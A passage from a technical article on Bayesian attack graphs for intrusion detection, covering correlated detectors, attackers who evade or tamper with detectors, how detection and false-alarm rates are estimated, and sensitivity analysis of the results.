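which reduces to a product of separate ratios only if the detectors are independent. They tried the ranking on half an hour of web traffic at Georgia Tech, with added attacks, using Snort and two detectors of unusual traffic called PAYL and NetAD. An alert from PAYL alone turned out to deserve priority over a joint alert from Snort and NetAD, so the number of detectors that agree can be a poor guide.

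Fully modelling the dependence among ten detectors requires a probability for each of 1,024 patterns of alerts and silences, both with and without an intrusion. Few organisations have seen enough real intrusions to estimate how often even the common patterns occur during one. Practical methods therefore model only the dependence that matters most.

### A node for the shared cause

If the defender knows what sets off both detectors, they can add that cause to the graph as its own node, with arrows to both sensor nodes. Suppose a vulnerability scan happens in 2% of months. In months without an intruder, each detector alerts with probability 0.9 if there was a scan and 0.002 if there was not. Each detector's false-alarm rate is then still about 2%, and the second detector repeats about 81% of the first one's false alarms, much as before.

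After two alerts, the graph again puts C at about 43%. The new node also tells the team what to check next.

| What the maintenance record shows | C | W |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet checked | 43% | 17% |
| A scan took place | 2.2% | 0.88% |
| No scan took place | 99.97% | 40% |

This is explaining away again, with a harmless explanation in place of a second compromised machine.

The bottom row deserves less trust because it assumes that all other false alarms are independent, which makes the chance of two in the same month one in 250,000. If another harmless event has even a 0.1% monthly chance of setting off both detectors, C falls to 92%. A modeller should allow for shared causes that nobody has thought of, especially when a result is this close to certainty.

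### Merging duplicate alerts

A cruder remedy is to combine related alerts before they reach the graph. *ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes an antivirus tool that does this when identifying a malicious file's family. If products known to be related give the same answer, the tool counts them as one vote. *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports on Phishing* (2022) warned that highly correlated web address scanners can otherwise bias a majority vote, even when they have good individual records.

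The simplest way to merge the two cluster detectors is to use a single sensor node that reports an alert if either detector does. This node has a detection rate of 0.77 and a false-alarm rate of 0.024, and the probability of W after an alert is 15.3%. The full calculation gives 17.3% when both detectors alert and 10.1% when only one does. The merged node loses that distinction but avoids the erroneous figure of 38.4%.

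Merging alerts can also make the probability too low. If the two detectors were in fact independent, the same merger would put W at 12.3% after two alerts that should have put it at 38.4%. When repeated alerts are combined within a time window, a short window leaves duplicates, while a long one can combine two separate intrusions. Even so, many published systems combine alerts in some way. Agiollo and colleagues found that combining alerts was the main purpose of most of the 46 works in their survey that build attack graphs from alerts.

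An analyst can partially discount an alert rather than count it twice or discard it. Zomlot, Sundaramurthy and colleagues (2011), in *Prioritizing Intrusion Analysis Using Dempster-Shafer Theory*, treat each Snort rule as a separate sensor and look for rules that support more than one conclusion. They use Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets an analyst assign some belief to "don't know" and requires no prior probability of attack.

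In one example, two signs suggest that a machine is compromised. It appears to be probing two neighbours, with a belief of 0.68 for the first and 0.60 for the second. The standard rule for independent evidence combines these into 1 − 0.32 × 0.40 = 0.87. But the same Snort rule contributed to both signs and supplied nearly all of the support for the second. Correcting for this overlap lowers the combined belief to 0.68, so the second sign adds almost nothing.

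Zomlot and colleagues found that the corrected rule separated true alerts from false ones better than the standard rule on two sets of simulated network traffic, from 1998 and 1999. They acknowledge that the traffic is old and artificial, but that matters less for comparing two rules than for claiming accuracy on a live network. The results are degrees of belief for ranking alerts, so a defender could not enter the 0.68 in a Bayesian attack graph as a probability.

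### A test with unreliable alert types

A few bad rules often cause most of the false alarms. Tabia and Leray (2010), in *Handling IDS' Reliability in Alert Correlation*, tested the effect of discounting alerts from such rules in a Bayesian network. The network predicts severe attacks from the minor alerts that often precede them. One node represents the severe attack, and a tree of links among the alert nodes represents how alert types tend to occur together.

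Tabia and Leray then gave each alert type a reliability node, which is the same as a sensor node. They derived it from Pearl's method of virtual evidence.

The data came from Snort on a university campus network in the summer of 2007. The model used 27 types of minor alert to predict nine severe web attacks. It was trained on one month of alerts and tested on the next.

| | Without reliability nodes | With reliability nodes |
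|---|---|---|
| Severe attacks predicted | 76.92% | 73.88% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.58% | 0.74% |
| False alarms a day | 29 | 13 |

Tabia and Leray corrected only the three alert types that produced most of the false alerts, yet this cut false alarms by more than half and lowered the average share of attacks predicted by only three percentage points. The trade-off seems good overall, but the loss was larger for some attacks. For one denial-of-service attack, the share predicted fell from 56% to 37%. Letting the model abstain when it was unsure lowered the false-alarm rate only a little further, to 0.65%, and reduced the share of attacks predicted to 65%.

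The results in the table are weaker evidence about real intrusions than they appear, because the "severe attacks" were themselves high-severity Snort alerts. The same detector therefore produced both the predictors and the outcomes being predicted. If a harmless event set off a minor rule and then a severe one, the test would count that as a successful prediction. Tabia and Leray also had no recording of the original traffic, so they could not model attacks that Snort had missed.

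Another problem is that Tabia and Leray trained their model on raw alerts, so its probabilities already reflected the false ones. The reliability nodes then discounted the same alerts again, which may account for some of the lost predictions. Tabia and Leray suggest using the reliability figures during training as well, which would be better. The reliability nodes also err independently of each other, so two alert types that share a harmless trigger would still count as two pieces of evidence.

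### One attacker who evades every detector

Shared misses are more dangerous than shared false alarms because they make a compromised network look clean. Suppose the prior probability that an attacker has already reached the weights is 0.8%, with 0.6% for ordinary attackers and 0.2% for skilled ones. The storage detector has a daily detection rate of 0.6 against ordinary attackers and 0.05 against skilled ones, and a daily false-alarm rate of 0.01. Ten days pass without an alert, and nobody new breaks in.

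Three quarters of the prior belongs to ordinary attackers, so the average detection rate is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.4625, and the average chance of silence on a given day is 0.5375. A model that uses this average finds

P(ten silent days given W) = 0.5375¹⁰ = 0.2%

The correct calculation keeps the two types apart:

P(ten silent days given W) = 0.75 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.25 × 0.95¹⁰ = 15%

If nobody has reached the weights, the probability of ten days without an alert is 90%. The probability of W is therefore 0.13%. The model with the average rate gives 0.0018%, which is too low by a factor of more than 70, and the gap widens with each further day without an alert.

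| Silent days | W with two attacker types | W with the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44% | 0.44% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.038% |
| 10 | 0.13% | 0.0018% |
| 30 | 0.058% | about 1 in 11 billion |

The average is right for the first day but not for later days, because the detector's results on different days are not independent. An attacker who evaded the detector on Monday is probably skilled and will probably evade it again on Tuesday. After ten days, almost all of the remaining 0.13% comes from skilled attackers, whom the detector rarely catches.

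An alert would also be weaker evidence on the eleventh day than on the first. On the first day, it would have raised W from 0.8% to 27%. After ten silent days, it raises W only to 0.67%, because ordinary attackers are nearly ruled out and the likelihood ratio for a skilled attacker is 0.05 / 0.01 = 5.

The remedy is to add a node for the attacker's type, with an arrow to every sensor node whose detection rate depends on it, including those on different machines. Suppose one attacker in ten can avoid all three monthly detectors in the example network, which then alert only as often as they would in a clean month. If all three stay silent, W is 0.11%. Treating the detectors as independent, with the same average detection rates, would give 0.06%. The original calculation, which assumed that no attacker had this skill, gave 0.036%.

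Kim and Dán's filter allows for different types of attacker, each with its own chances of choosing an exploit, succeeding with it and setting off each alert. The filter keeps a probability for every combination of network state and attacker type. The defender does not know the attacker's type but must list the possible types in advance. Kim and Dán assume that the type stays fixed during an attack, reasoning that attackers use their best techniques from the start. This is debatable, since an attacker may save a rare technique for when an easier one fails.

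Their simulations include only two types, a malicious attacker and a benign user who attempts no exploits, so they do not test whether the filter can recognise a skilled attacker. The filter also treats false alarms as independent of each other, so it would still need a shared-cause node for a network scan.

An attacker-type node requires an estimate of how common skilled attackers are, and after a long period without alerts, W is almost proportional to that estimate. If the prior for skilled attackers were 0.1% instead of 0.2%, W after ten days without alerts would be 0.07% instead of 0.13%. Relying on records of past incidents biases the estimate because they leave out undetected attackers.

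### Attackers who interfere with detectors

An attacker can also deliberately make several detectors fail together, by provoking false alarms or by disabling logs they all depend on.

Suppose somebody outside the network triggers the cluster detector in 30% of months, whether or not anyone controls the cluster account. The detector now alerts in 31.4% of months when C is false and 79% of months when C is true. The likelihood ratio of an alert falls from 35 to 2.5, and W should be 1.9% after an alert instead of 16.1%. A defender who keeps using the old rates will investigate false alarms, and one who switches off the rule will lose genuine alerts too.

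However, an intruder may provoke alerts as cover for a real attack. If provoked alerts occur in 30% of the months when C is true and 1% of those when it is false, W is 13.5% after an alert. A flood of obviously false alerts is then a reason for concern. The defender's response should depend on who is likely causing the alerts, so deliberate provocation needs its own node, with a probability that depends on whether an intruder is present.

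Disabled logging can make the defender's estimate too low or too high. Suppose all three detectors in the example network send their reports through one log server, and the server stops for the month. If the software wrongly records three silences, W falls to 0.036%. If it records missing data, and an outage is five times as likely when an attacker controls the cluster account, as in the earlier example of an offline detector, W rises to 3.5%. But if the modeller attaches a separate outage node to C for each detector, the graph counts the outage three times instead of once, which multiplies the odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 and raises W to 28%.

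An extra detector is therefore most useful if an intruder cannot disable it along with the others. One that keeps its own logs under a different administrator's account may add more than a better detector that reads the same logs as an existing one.

A false-alarm rate measured in a quiet period will be too low once an attacker starts triggering alerts on purpose, and a detection rate measured against attackers who left the logs alone will be too high against one who tampers with them. Estimates of how often detectors fail together have the same weakness. Two detectors that never failed together in years of ordinary operation may still do so when an intruder disables the log server they share.

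## Where detection and false-alarm rates come from

A sensor node needs a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. To estimate the detection rate, a team needs data from periods when an attacker was certainly present, which are so rare that the team usually has to stage attacks. The false-alarm rate requires data from periods when no attacker was present, which are common but hard to identify with certainty.

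### Staging attacks to measure detection

In an attack exercise, testers carry out the event that the detector monitors, and the team counts how often the detector alerts. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) explains that this becomes a measurement rather than a demonstration when the testers write down the sequence of attacker behaviours first, then run it identically against every configuration.

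The exercise also has to match the definition of the rate. The cluster detector's 0.7 is the chance of at least one alert in a month when an attacker controls the cluster account. A one-afternoon test will probably give a lower figure if the detector responds to continued use of the account.

The best-known public exercises are the ATT&CK Evaluations, run by the American non-profit MITRE. In the 2025 round, MITRE (2025) imitated a criminal group called Scattered Spider and a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group called Mustang Panda. Sophos, one of the eleven security companies that took part, reports that its product detected all 16 attack steps and all 90 sub-steps. This result comes from the "Configuration Change" run, so it may not apply to the product with its original settings.

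In *StealthCup* (Kern, Steffan and colleagues, 2025), twelve teams, nine of them from professional security companies, attacked identical copies of a network and lost points for every alert they set off. Seven detector configurations monitored the attacks. Of the 32 attack techniques the teams used, 11 raised no alert in any configuration.

A team can repeat attacks thousands of times on an emulated network, a working virtual copy of a real one. Kim Hammar built one for the doctoral thesis *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*. In it, an average of 20 simulated clients arrive every 30 seconds, and three scripted attackers run fixed sequences of scans and exploits. Hammar estimated the alert distributions from 21,000 intervals of 30 seconds each, about a week of data.

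*Scalable Learning of Intrusion Responses through Recursive Decomposition* (2023) estimates a separate distribution for each of 64 nodes, which is closer to what an attack graph needs.

With 21,000 samples, chance variation hardly matters, but the samples all come from three scripts and cannot show how a fourth attacker would behave. Hammar acknowledges that a fixed attacker limits the practical use of these results, and a later chapter models an attacker who adapts to the defender. False-alarm data from an emulated network are similarly limited because they depend on how closely the simulated clients resemble real users.

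### Finding periods without an attacker

The simplest estimate of a false-alarm rate is the share of periods without an intrusion in which the detector alerted. In *Ruling the Unruly*, Teuwen and Zambon (2025) calculated a similar measure using data from a commercial security operations centre, a team that monitors networks for its clients. The data covered two organisations over 390 days and contained about 30 million network alerts but only 42 incidents. For each detection rule, they subtracted the number of incidents it detected from the number of alerts it produced, then divided by the number of days it was active.

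The result is an average number of unnecessary alerts a day, which is not the same as a false-alarm rate. A rule that averages two a day might produce two every day, or sixty on one day each month. In the second case, the chance of a false alarm on a given day is about 3%. The method also counts repeated alerts from one real incident as unnecessary, and it relies on the centre's belief, based on contact with its customers, that it had missed no incidents.

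If nobody can confirm that a period was free of attacks, a team can use analysts' verdicts on individual alerts, but these are often wrong. *SIR-Bench* (2026) estimates that experienced analysts recognise 85–90% of real attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alerts. Suppose one alert in 100 is genuine and analysts perform at the middle of both ranges. They will confirm about 26 of the 100 alerts, nearly all wrongly. A team that trusted these verdicts would count about 74 false alerts instead of 99, and so set the false-alarm rate a quarter too low.

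Analysts' accuracy also depends on the share of genuine alarms they are used to. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes earlier work by Dutt and others in which one group trained on alarms that were 52% genuine and another on alarms that were 12% genuine. The first group then judged a new set of alarms more accurately.

Without exercises or quiet periods to measure the rates, someone has to guess them. It helps to record the weight of each guess as a number of imaginary trials. For example, an expert might estimate a detection rate of 70% and give that estimate the same weight as ten exercises, seven of them detected. If the detector then catches two of five real exercises, the estimate becomes (7 + 2) / (10 + 5) = 60%.

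Even a well-measured rate goes out of date when someone changes the detection rule. *The Exclusion Ratchet* examines nine years of changes to a public collection of rules written in Sigma, a common rule format. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and about 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

### What the published figures measure

Many percentages in recent publications look like error rates, but few have the denominator required for a sensor node. *ADR* (2026), for example, describes a system that monitors AI agents inside a company and sends suspicious sessions to analysts. The analysts judged 34% of these sessions to be true positives and 49% false positives. The other 17% were correct detections of harmless activity, mostly by the company's security testers.

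In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) assembled eight sets of labelled alerts. One set came from 44 servers in a working company network, on which they had simulated an attack.

| Source | Published figure | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Sophos | 100% detected | 90 sub-steps in two emulated campaigns |
| Kern and colleagues | 34% missed by every configuration | 32 attack techniques |
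| Kern and colleagues | "False-positive rate" of 68–95% for Wazuh, an open-source detector | All of Wazuh's alerts in one team's attack |
| *ADR* | 49% false | Sessions sent to analysts |
| Uetz and colleagues | 12% genuine | 15,060 alerts from the company network in under six days |
| Yang and colleagues | 0.01% linked to successful attacks | All alerts that the security team received |
| *SIR-Bench* | 70–80% of false alerts dismissed | False alerts that analysts reviewed |

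None of these figures can go straight into a sensor node's table. Even a formally defined false-positive rate may not be the one the table needs. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines it as the share of harmless alerts that an analyst labels malicious. That is the analyst's error rate, not the sensor's, because the denominator leaves out harmless activity that never caused an alert.

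### Why the share of false alerts is not the false-alarm rate

Security teams often know what share of their alerts is false, but that share depends on how much harmless activity surrounds the attack, as well as on the detector. In the data of Uetz and colleagues, 3% of the Sigma alerts were genuine in a 27-day recording, compared with 98% in a 19-minute one. On the same simulated network with the same attacks, a third of Wazuh's alerts were genuine, compared with fewer than 1% of those from Suricata, which inspects network traffic.

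The *ADR* figures don't include the total number of harmless sessions, which is needed to calculate the false-alarm rate. Of every 1,000 sessions that analysts reviewed, 490 were false positives. If the agents had run 100,000 harmless sessions for every 1,000 reviewed, the false-alarm rate would be 0.49% per session. If they had run ten million, it would be 0.0049%.

Using the share of alerts that were false as the false-alarm rate can make a detector look useless or perfect. Entering 93% for Wazuh would limit the likelihood ratio of an alert to at most 1 / 0.93 = 1.08. One commercial product in the same competition raised no false alerts in the three attacks that Kern and colleagues analysed in detail, and entering 0% would make each of its alerts proof of compromise. But the test network had almost no ordinary user activity, so there was little to set off a false alarm.

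A team can convert the share if it also knows how often the detector alerts. In the example network, the laptop detector alerts in 8.75% of months, and 54.3% of those are false alarms. An attacker is absent from the laptop in 95% of months, so

false-alarm rate = 0.543 × 0.0875 / 0.95 = 5%

The conversion is rougher for the company network, where 13,194 false alerts over 44 servers and 5.8 days average about 52 per server per day. Unless these alerts were concentrated on a few servers or in short bursts, a node that recorded only whether a server had any alert that day would nearly always be set to "alert".

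### Rates per login, per day and per month

A false-alarm rate has a unit, and a common mistake is to combine a rate in one unit with a sensor node in another. Suppose a detector checks every login to the cluster and raises a false alarm on one harmless login in 10,000. That sounds excellent. With 500 logins a day, however, the chance of at least one false alarm is

per day: 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ = 4.9%

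per 30-day month: 1 − 0.9999¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 78%

A monthly sensor node that records whether there was any alert therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most 1 / 0.777 = 1.29, even if the detector never misses an attacker. An alert can raise the probability of C, the event that an attacker controls the cluster account, from 1.9% to at most 2.4%. Entering 0.0001 as the false-alarm rate, with a detection rate of 0.7, would give a likelihood ratio of 7,000 and a probability of 99%.

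The rate of 0.0001 is correct if the prior is also per login. Suppose an attacker who controls the account logs in once that month. Any given login then has a 0.01894 / 15,000 chance of being the attacker's, or about one in 790,000. If the login is flagged, a likelihood ratio of 7,000 raises that chance to 0.9%.

The choice of period also affects how strong the evidence from an alert can be. A daily node for the same detector can have a likelihood ratio of up to 20, because most days have no false alarm. The calculation above assumes that false alarms on different logins are independent. If they come in bursts, fewer days and months will contain one than the calculation predicts, so it is better to measure the daily or monthly rate directly.

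### What a small sample can show

Suppose a detector catches 14 of 20 exercises. The obvious estimate of its detection rate is 70%, but a somewhat better or worse detector could easily have given the same result. Bayes' rule can describe this uncertainty too. Starting from a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, the mean after the exercises is

(14 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 68%

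and there is a 95% chance that the rate lies between about 48% and 85%. With 56 detections in 80 exercises, the range would narrow to about 59% to 79%.

These ranges assume that the exercises are independent trials. If the 90 sub-steps that Sophos detected were independent, the same method would give a 95% chance that the detection rate is above 96.8%. If the two campaigns counted as only two trials, it would give a 95% chance that the rate is above 37%.

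A record without false alarms also leaves the true rate uncertain. If a detector raises none in 100 quiet periods, the mean estimate of its false-alarm rate is 1 / 102, or about 1%, but a rate near 3% is still plausible, by the rule of thumb that the upper limit is three divided by the number of periods. According to TechSpective's *mitre doesnt pick winners* (2025), CrowdStrike announced zero false positives in the 2025 MITRE round. To turn that into a false-alarm rate, a buyer would need to know how much harmless activity the test included.

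Estimating a monthly rate from quiet months is slow, since 100 months is more than eight years. Using 100 quiet days instead gives only weak evidence about the monthly rate, because a daily rate of 3% would mean a false alarm in about 60% of months. Combining data from similar machines is faster, but a software update that sets off fifty detectors at once counts as only one event.

Relative to its size, the false-alarm rate is usually less certain than the detection rate. Here the 95% range for the detection rate spans less than a factor of two, while the range for the false-alarm rate runs from about 0.025% to 3.6%, a factor of more than 100.

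### One alert and several alerts

For a single alert, only the means of the uncertain rates matter. The probability of an alert during an attack is the mean detection rate, which is the average of the plausible rates weighted by how plausible each is. Likewise, the probability of an alert when there is no attack is the mean false-alarm rate.

The mean rates are not enough to interpret repeated alerts from the same detector, because each alert is also evidence about the detector. If there is no attacker, the first alert is a false alarm, which suggests that the false-alarm rate is higher than the team thought. The next table continues the example with 14 detections in 20 exercises and no false alarms in 100 quiet periods. It assumes that an attacker is present in all three periods or in none.

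| Alert | Mean detection rate | Mean false-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15/22 = 68% | 1/102 = 0.98% | 70 |
| Second in a row | 16/23 = 70% | 2/103 = 1.9% | 36 |
| Third in a row | 17/24 = 71% | 3/104 = 2.9% | 25 |

Using the original mean rates for every alert would give each one a likelihood ratio of 70, which would overstate the combined evidence of all three by a factor of more than five.

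Using only the mean detection rate also makes a long run without alerts look too reassuring, as it did with the two types of attacker in the previous section. The chance that this detector misses an attacker ten times in a row is 0.0011% when calculated from the mean alone, but 0.018% when the calculation allows for uncertainty about the detection rate.

If two different detectors alert once each, the mean of each rate is again enough, provided that the detectors err independently and the team estimated their rates from separate data.

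### Whether exercises resemble real attacks

Running more exercises reduces random error in the estimated detection rate but does not make the testers behave more like real intruders. Kern and colleagues criticise the MITRE evaluations for relying on dated reports about attackers and assuming that each intrusion begins with common malware. The attack steps are also public, so vendors can prepare for them. A detection rate from such a test is likely to overstate how often the product would detect an attacker the vendor did not expect.

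For their own competition, Kern and colleagues compared the teams' techniques with those listed in a US government advisory on Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored group. The test network allowed 28 of the group's techniques, and the teams used all of them. This is good evidence that the competition covered relevant techniques, but it doesn't establish that the teams used them as often or as carefully as the group does.

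The competition could also have made detection look harder than it is. The teams saw their alerts almost immediately and could reset the network and try again, whereas a real intruder may not know which actions set off an alert. But the teams had only one day, while a real intruder can take months.

Tests of false alarms can be unrepresentative too. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that the 2025 round dropped one test because legitimate administration was difficult to distinguish from malicious activity. A detector will probably have the same difficulty in daily use, so leaving out such cases makes products look better at telling the two apart than they are.

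A cautious team can give exercises less weight than real intrusions. If it counts 20 exercises as only five intrusions, 14 detections count as 3.5. The mean detection rate falls only slightly, from 68% to 64%, but the range around it becomes much wider. The lower weight allows for exercises being less informative than real attacks, but it doesn't correct a consistent bias. If the team thinks the testers were easier to catch than real intruders, it has to lower the rate itself or use separate rates for different types of attacker.

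### The case for doing without priors

Zomlot and colleagues argue that reliable error rates are too hard to obtain for Bayesian analysis of intrusions, and that the prior probability of an attack is "hard if not impossible to obtain". They use Dempster–Shafer theory instead. An analyst who has 10% confidence in an alert then assigns a belief of 0.1 to "attack", 0 to "no attack" and 0.9 to "don't know". Probability theory would assign the remaining 0.9 to "no attack". They find this counter-intuitive because an alert is not a reason to believe that there is no attack.

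A Bayesian can reply that the 90% probability of no attack comes from the prior. If the prior probability of an attack was 0.5%, an alert that raises it to 10% has multiplied the odds of an attack by 22 and lowered the probability of no attack from 99.5% to 90%.

Zomlot and colleagues also point out that probability theory assigns 50% to heads for a coin of unknown bias, just as for a fair coin, which appears to hide the ignorance about the bias. But the two cases differ once evidence arrives. After ten heads in a row, the chance of another is still 50% for a coin known to be fair, but 11/12, or 92%, for a coin of unknown bias with a uniform prior. A distribution over an unknown rate can therefore express ignorance without a separate "don't know".

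The belief of 0.1 also needs a basis. If it reflects how often such alerts were genuine in the past, it already includes the base rate, like the 0.6 that Zhai and colleagues used, and the analyst can no longer change the prior separately.

More seriously, alerts in this scheme can only increase belief in an attack. Twenty independent alerts with a belief of 0.1 each combine to a belief of 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, even if the network produces twenty such alerts in every week without an attack. A Bayesian model would compare how often twenty alerts occur with and without an attacker, so the same alerts might provide no evidence of an attack.

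The objection about priors still has force, because no organisation has enough known break-ins at its own weight store to measure how often they occur. Zomlot and colleagues found that changing their ratings of detector quality had little effect on their results, but they were testing how well the method ranked alerts, and a ranking can stay the same even when the underlying numbers are badly wrong. A team that only needs to decide which alert to investigate first can use the Dempster–Shafer method and avoid the difficult task of estimating a prior. A defender who has to decide whether to shut down the cluster needs a probability, and can calculate one for each of several plausible priors.

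## How far the answer depends on the assumed error rates

A detector's error rates are usually rough estimates, so a defender has to know how far a wrong rate would shift the result. Sensitivity analysis is the practice of changing an input and recalculating to find out. For a single detector, the odds form of Bayes' rule already gives the pattern:

odds after an alert = prior odds × detection rate / false-alarm rate

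odds after silence = prior odds × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

If the true false-alarm rate is twice the assumed one, the odds of compromise after an alert should be half as high. The effect of an error depends on its size relative to the rate. One percentage point is half of a 2% false-alarm rate but only a seventieth of a 70% detection rate, so small errors in a low false-alarm rate matter most after an alert.

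When no alert fires, the miss rate is the error rate that most affects the odds of compromise. Raising the detection rate from 98% to 99% cuts the miss rate from 2% to 1%, which halves those odds. A small false-alarm rate has little effect because the odds are divided by one minus that rate, which is close to 1.

### After an alert

The next table gives W, the probability that an attacker has reached the weight store, after an alert from the cluster detector alone. The detection rate stays at 0.7.

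| False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of an alert | W |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 350 | 34.8% |
| 0.5% | 140 | 29.2% |
| 2% | 35 | 16.1% |
| 5% | 14 | 8.5% |
| 10% | 7 | 4.8% |

Here the false-alarm rate stays at 2% and the detection rate varies.

| Detection rate | Likelihood ratio of an alert | W |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 13.0% |
| 0.7 | 35 | 16.1% |
| 0.9 | 45 | 18.6% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate by 1.8 percentage points, from 2% to 0.2%, more than doubles W. Raising the detection rate by 20 points adds only 2.5 points to W. For very small changes, a percentage point of false-alarm rate has 35 times the effect on W of a percentage point of detection rate. This factor equals the alert's likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. So the stronger the evidence from an alert, the more precisely the defender needs to know the false-alarm rate.

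Rounding a low false-alarm rate down to zero causes an especially large error in the result. Muñoz-González and colleagues assume no false alarms in their main model, which would put W at 40% here. Overstating the rate by the same amount, at 4%, would put W at 10.1%.

Test records leave much more doubt than that. Suppose the cluster detector had the record from the previous section, with 14 detections in 20 staged attacks and no false alarms in 100 quiet months. At its mean rates, W would be 22.9% after an alert. Varying the detection rate over its 95% range would move W between 19.4% and 25.0%, while varying the false-alarm rate over its 95% range would move W between 10.7% and 39.3%.

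### After silence

Suppose the laptop and cluster detectors have both alerted, which puts W at 34.1%, and the storage detector stays silent. Its false-alarm rate is 1%.

| Detection rate of the storage detector | Miss rate | W |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 29.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 17.3% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.5% |

Raising the detection rate from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts W, the probability of compromise given no alert, to about a fifth of its previous value. Raising it from 0.60 to 0.64 lowers W only from 17.3% to 15.8%. With the detection rate at 0.60, raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 10% increases W only from 17.3% to 18.7%.

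A slight error in the assumed detection rate of a weak detector therefore does little harm, because the absence of an alert was never very reassuring. The same error is more dangerous when the team believes the detector is nearly perfect. If a vendor claims a detection rate of 99% and the true rate is 95%, the team will think the weights are five times safer than they are when there is no alert.

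### Working backwards from a decision

A team often needs to know only whether a probability is above some threshold. Suppose it will shut down the cluster if W exceeds 10%. Since W is 0.4 × C after a cluster alert, C must exceed 25%, which means odds above 1/3. The prior odds of C are 0.0193, so the alert needs a likelihood ratio above

(1/3) / 0.0193 = 17.27

With a detection rate of 0.7, the false-alarm rate must then be below 0.7 / 17.27, or about 4.1%. The limit would be 2.9% if the detection rate were 0.5 and 5.2% if it were 0.9.

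It is easier to judge whether the decision changes within the plausible range of false-alarm rates than to find the exact rate. If the team is confident that the rate is between 1% and 3%, the decision is the same throughout that range. If the plausible range is 2% to 8%, measuring the rate more precisely is worth the effort.

The same method can show when a decision requires a higher detection rate than a team can support with tests. Suppose the team will end its response to the two upstream alerts only if the lack of an alert from the storage detector brings W below 1%. That requires a detection rate above 98.1%. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, the team would need to run about 155 staged attacks without a miss to support such a rate. Few teams will have run that many, so most should look for other evidence about the weight store.

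### A limit that holds for any network

The two formulas at the start of this section cover one detector and the event it monitors. In a whole graph, a rate can affect a distant event by several routes. Chan and Darwiche (2011), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, proved a limit that does not depend on the graph's structure. If somebody changes one probability in the table of a true-or-false node, then for any event and any fixed evidence

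|change in the log-odds of the event| ≤ |change in the log-odds of that probability|

where log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. In other words, the odds of the event cannot change by a larger factor than the odds of the altered number.

Lowering the cluster detector's false-alarm rate from 2% to 1% reduces the odds of a false alarm by a factor of 2.02. The odds of C after an alert double, which is almost the largest change that factor allows. The odds of W rise by a factor of only 1.55, because the probability of W would be only 40% even if C were certain.

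Chan and Darwiche began with a small Bayesian network about a building's fire alarm. When people are reported to be leaving the building but there is no smoke, the network gives a 50% probability that somebody tampered with the alarm. They wanted that probability to be at least 65% and used SamIam, a program from their group, to find a single number they could change. Cutting the probability of a false report by about half a percentage point, from 1% to 0.47%, was enough to raise the probability of tampering by 15 points.

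However small a change in the assumed false-alarm rate is in percentage points, it can change the probability of an intrusion by tens of points if the intrusion is rare enough. Suppose an intrusion has a prior probability of one in 10,000, and the detector never misses it but has a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. An alert then makes the intrusion about 50% likely. Rounding the false-alarm rate down to zero, a change of 0.01 percentage points, raises that to 100%.

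The limit also explains why some answers seem robust. Suppose the answer is 90% and the defender can tolerate an error of five percentage points. The theorem guarantees that the answer stays within that tolerance if a single rate assumed to be 2% is actually between 1.3% and 3.1%. If the answer is 60%, the guaranteed range shrinks to between 1.6% and 2.4%. Chan and Darwiche think this explains why earlier experiments by Pradhan and others found Bayesian networks robust when the answers were at least 90%. Kjærulff and van der Gaag, in *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* (2013), considered the experimental evidence for robustness inconclusive.

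Answers near zero are also robust only in percentage points. When all three detectors in the example network are silent, W is 0.036%. Removing all three would raise it to 0.76%, which is less than one percentage point higher but 21 times as large. For something as harmful as the theft of model weights, that factor matters more than the difference in percentage points.

### Two studies that found robustness

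Xie and colleagues used SamIam to test the sensitivity of their attack graph. They looked for the smallest change to a single input that would shift an answer by 5%, 10% or 15%. One answer was an 83.13% probability that an attacker had compromised the web server. Moving it by 5% in either direction required changing an input by at least 5%. The other experiments showed the same pattern, and the researchers concluded that the model does not amplify errors in its inputs.

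The example network fails this test if the changes are in percentage points. After a cluster alert, C is 40.3%. Lowering the false-alarm rate by only 0.37, 0.67 or 0.91 points raises C by 5, 10 or 15 points respectively, so in each case the error in C is at least 13 times the error in the false-alarm rate.

When changes are measured as proportions, the calculation in the example does not amplify an error in the false-alarm rate, which has to fall by nearly a fifth to raise C by an eighth. But after a short test, the rate can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and an error that large can make C badly wrong even without amplification.

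Xie and colleagues use their result to justify letting experts choose probabilities from six coarse levels. That is reasonable for the chance that an exploit works, where they doubt that anyone can tell 75% from 80%. They also suggest using the levels for detectors' error rates, which is a mistake because the lowest two, "impossible" (0%) and "improbable" (15%), are too far apart. For the cluster detector, they would put the probability of W after an alert at 40% and 3.3% respectively, and experts could not choose a level that gives a value in between.

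*Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* describes tests on a network of 11 virtual machines with about a hundred vulnerabilities. In six scenarios, detectors reported or missed the steps of a three-step attack. The tests varied both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate from 0 to 30%.

| Rate varied | Effect on the ranking of machines | Effect on their probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | None | Almost none |
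| False-alarm rate | None | Moderate in three scenarios, mostly between 0 and 5% |

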